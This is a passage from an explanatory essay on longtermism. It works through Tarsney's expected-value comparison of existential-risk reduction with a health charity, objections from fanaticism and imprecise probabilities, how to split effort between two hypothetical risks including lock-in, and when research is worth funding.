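A different objection to the longtermist view that the far future should mainly determine what we do is that we cannot predict our effects that far ahead. Tarsney tests one version of this objection by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is to give it to a very good health charity, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to spend it on reducing existential risk, for which he counts only the benefits more than a thousand years from now.

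He makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. The $1 million buys enough of that work to raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, the expected benefit is 0.00012 healthy years per year. At that rate, the $1 million would take about 83 million years to match the health charity.

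The benefit will probably not last that long. Another catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or a new species might have replaced us if we had died out. After either event, it no longer matters whether the $1 million saved us. Let *r* be the yearly chance of such an event. If humanity stays on Earth, reducing existential risk does more good than the health charity only if *r* is below about 0.000000012. If humanity settles space, the population grows enormously, so *r* can be as high as 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

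These thresholds are sensitive to how much the money achieves. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd implying that $1 million could reduce extinction risk by one in 10 million, five million times Tarsney's own figure. With that estimate, the benefits would overtake the health charity's within 17 years of the thousand-year mark in the model without space settlement. People who disagree about whether the far future should guide us may therefore disagree more about what charities can do now than about the distant future.

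Tarsney suspects that reforms to institutions or values have a higher *r* than preventing extinction, because later generations could undo them or achieve them anyway. If so, we should rank work on lock-in lower. Lock-in is by definition extremely hard to undo, but preventing it has a low *r* only if the freedom we protect also lasts. Suppose a tyranny would have a 1 in 10 million chance of ending each year, while a free civilisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into a similar tyranny. The two chances add up to an *r* of about 0.0001, nearly all of it from the danger to the free civilisation. Stopping one would-be dictator then gains about 10,000 years of freedom rather than 10 million, though work that makes all later attempts harder could gain far more.

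### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives his challenge if we maximise expected value. Suppose we give space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance, and give *r* a further 1 in 1,000 chance of being as low as one in a million per year. Even with his other pessimistic assumptions, reducing existential risk then does at least 47 times as much expected good as the health charity. But nearly all of that expected good comes from the one in a million chance that we settle space and *r* is that low.

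Many people find this kind of reasoning fanatical, because if a large enough prize can outweigh any improbability, whoever describes the largest prize wins the argument. Tarsney suggests measuring how far a choice depends on such reasoning by ignoring the best and worst possible outcomes, a little more at a time, until the choice changes. On his pessimistic figures, ignoring outcomes with a combined probability of around one in a billion billion might be enough to change it. On more optimistic figures, it might take one in 100 million or more. Philosophers disagree about whether we should ignore such small probabilities, and about how small a probability must be before we can ignore it.

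The objection is much stronger against putting the far future first than against ranking lock-in above other threats to the far future. A 0.3% chance is slightly lower than the chance of getting eight heads in a row, which is unlikely but possible. One person's chance of making the difference is only 10 in a million for our invented threat B and 3 in a million for A, so a rule that ignored everything below 1 in 10,000 would exclude work on both.

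Even when B's lead depends on the top of its range, the chances involved may not be tiny. Suppose B's median probability is 0.05%, with a 90% range from 0.005% to 0.5%. Its mean is 0.13%, which puts it ahead of A. If we ignore the top and bottom 5% of the distribution, the mean falls to 0.088%, just below the tie. But there is a one in twenty chance that B's probability is above 0.5%, and people buy insurance against risks of that size.

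Fanaticism, or letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide the ranking, is a danger when someone invents special stakes for lock-in, such as a tyrant who fills every reachable star system with suffering. We would also lose those star systems if we went extinct, so counting them for both risks removes part of lock-in's advantage. Some of the advantage remains if a universe full of misery is much worse than an empty one. Anyone who ranks lock-in first only because of that possibility is relying on tiny probabilities and should say so.

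### Probabilities that are only ranges

So far we have assumed that we can put weights on different values of the probability. But some philosophers think our evidence sometimes supports only an imprecise probability, meaning a range with no weights inside it. If we can say only that B's probability lies between 1 in 30,000 and 0.3%, then that probability has no mean. A is more pressing if the probability is below 0.09% and B is if it is above, so neither ranks higher.

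Imprecise probabilities may describe what we know more honestly than any lognormal curve. Tarsney assumes precise probabilities throughout and expects that longtermism may have more difficulty without them. But a person with one career still has to choose, and if she chooses A, she acts as if B's probability were below 0.09%, whether or not she believes it. A defender of imprecise probabilities can answer that either choice is reasonable and that she need not pretend the evidence favoured hers.

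We can still rule out some options with a range. If one more person working on some threat C would reduce its risk by one in a million, working on C is a worse choice than working on A, wherever B's probability lies. But the ends of the range are also judgements. Nobody has shown that the probability of lock-in can't be below 1 in 30,000 or above 0.3%, and if the range were wide enough, we couldn't rank lock-in against anything.

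### Spreading effort and helping against several risks

A society can divide its 1,030 people between A and B in proportion to the mean probabilities, instead of assigning everyone to the higher-ranked risk. With the earlier probabilities, 936 people would go to A and 94 to B. If B's mean probability is 0.8%, the split becomes 813 and 217, and if it is 1 in 30,000, B should get only one person.

Dividing people in this way also limits the harm from being wrong. Moving 64 people from A to B, to reach the split of 936 and 94, raises the risk from A by 0.03 percentage points. The move reduces the risk from B by 0.49 points if B's probability turns out to be 3%, but by almost nothing if it turns out to be 1 in 30,000. The case for spreading effort depends on diminishing returns, so it applies more to foundations and governments than to individuals. A $1,000 donation is too small to affect returns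 in either field, so the donor can give it all to the option that looks best.

Another response is to favour work that helps against several threats. Suppose a method for auditing AI systems is 70% as effective against each of A and B as specialist work on that threat. If B is equally likely to have either of Clare's two probabilities, one more person achieves the following, in millionths.

| Work | If B's probability is 0.3% | If it is 1 in 30,000 | Average |
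|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist work on A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist work on B | 10 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Audits that help with both | 9.1 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

Audits are the best choice, but only while we don't know B's probability. If they were less than about 63% effective, specialist work on B would be better. So work isn't the best choice just because it is slightly useful against many risks.

80,000 Hours suggests some work of this kind. Better protective equipment would help in a pandemic and make it harder for a hostile state to get its way by threatening to start one. Researchers could also work out which risks need a global institution and which ones individual states can handle. This could protect people from catastrophes without centralizing more power than necessary.

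### When research is worth paying for

A foundation could pay for research to improve a poor estimate instead of acting on it. How much it should pay depends on how likely the research is to change its decision and how much better the new decision would be.

Suppose a foundation has $1 million for specialists' salaries and again thinks B is equally likely to have either of Clare's probabilities. Without research, it should choose B, which gives an average reduction of 5.1 in a million per worker. With a perfect study, it would fund B half the time, for a reduction of 10 in a million, and A the other half, for 3, raising the average to 6.5. The foundation could therefore spend up to about $215,000, or 21.5% of its budget, on the study and still expect a larger total reduction than from funding B without it.

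No study of lock-in will be perfect. If the study is right 80% of the time and finds that B's probability is low, B's expected value falls to 2.1, so the foundation switches to A, which is worth 3. If it finds that B's probability is high, B's expected value rises to 8. The average of 3 and 8 is 5.5, which makes the study worth about $83,000. If the study is right only 70% of the time, B is still worth 3.1 after a discouraging result, so the foundation would fund B whatever the result and should pay nothing for the study.

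Greater uncertainty does not always make research more valuable. With the lognormal range from 0.03% to 3%, B's mean is nearly nine times the figure at which it ties with A. B's true probability has about a one in five chance of being below that figure, but the foundation would lose little by funding B in those cases. Even learning the true probability exactly would therefore be worth only about 1% of its budget.

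A published study can be worth more than this to society, because many donors can use it. The most useful study may be a survey of how many people already do relevant work on B, since nobody can observe the probability of lock-in directly. Such a survey would also cost far less than trying to forecast the next thousand years of politics. If it found 100 people instead of 30, the probability needed for a tie would rise from 0.09% to 0.3%.
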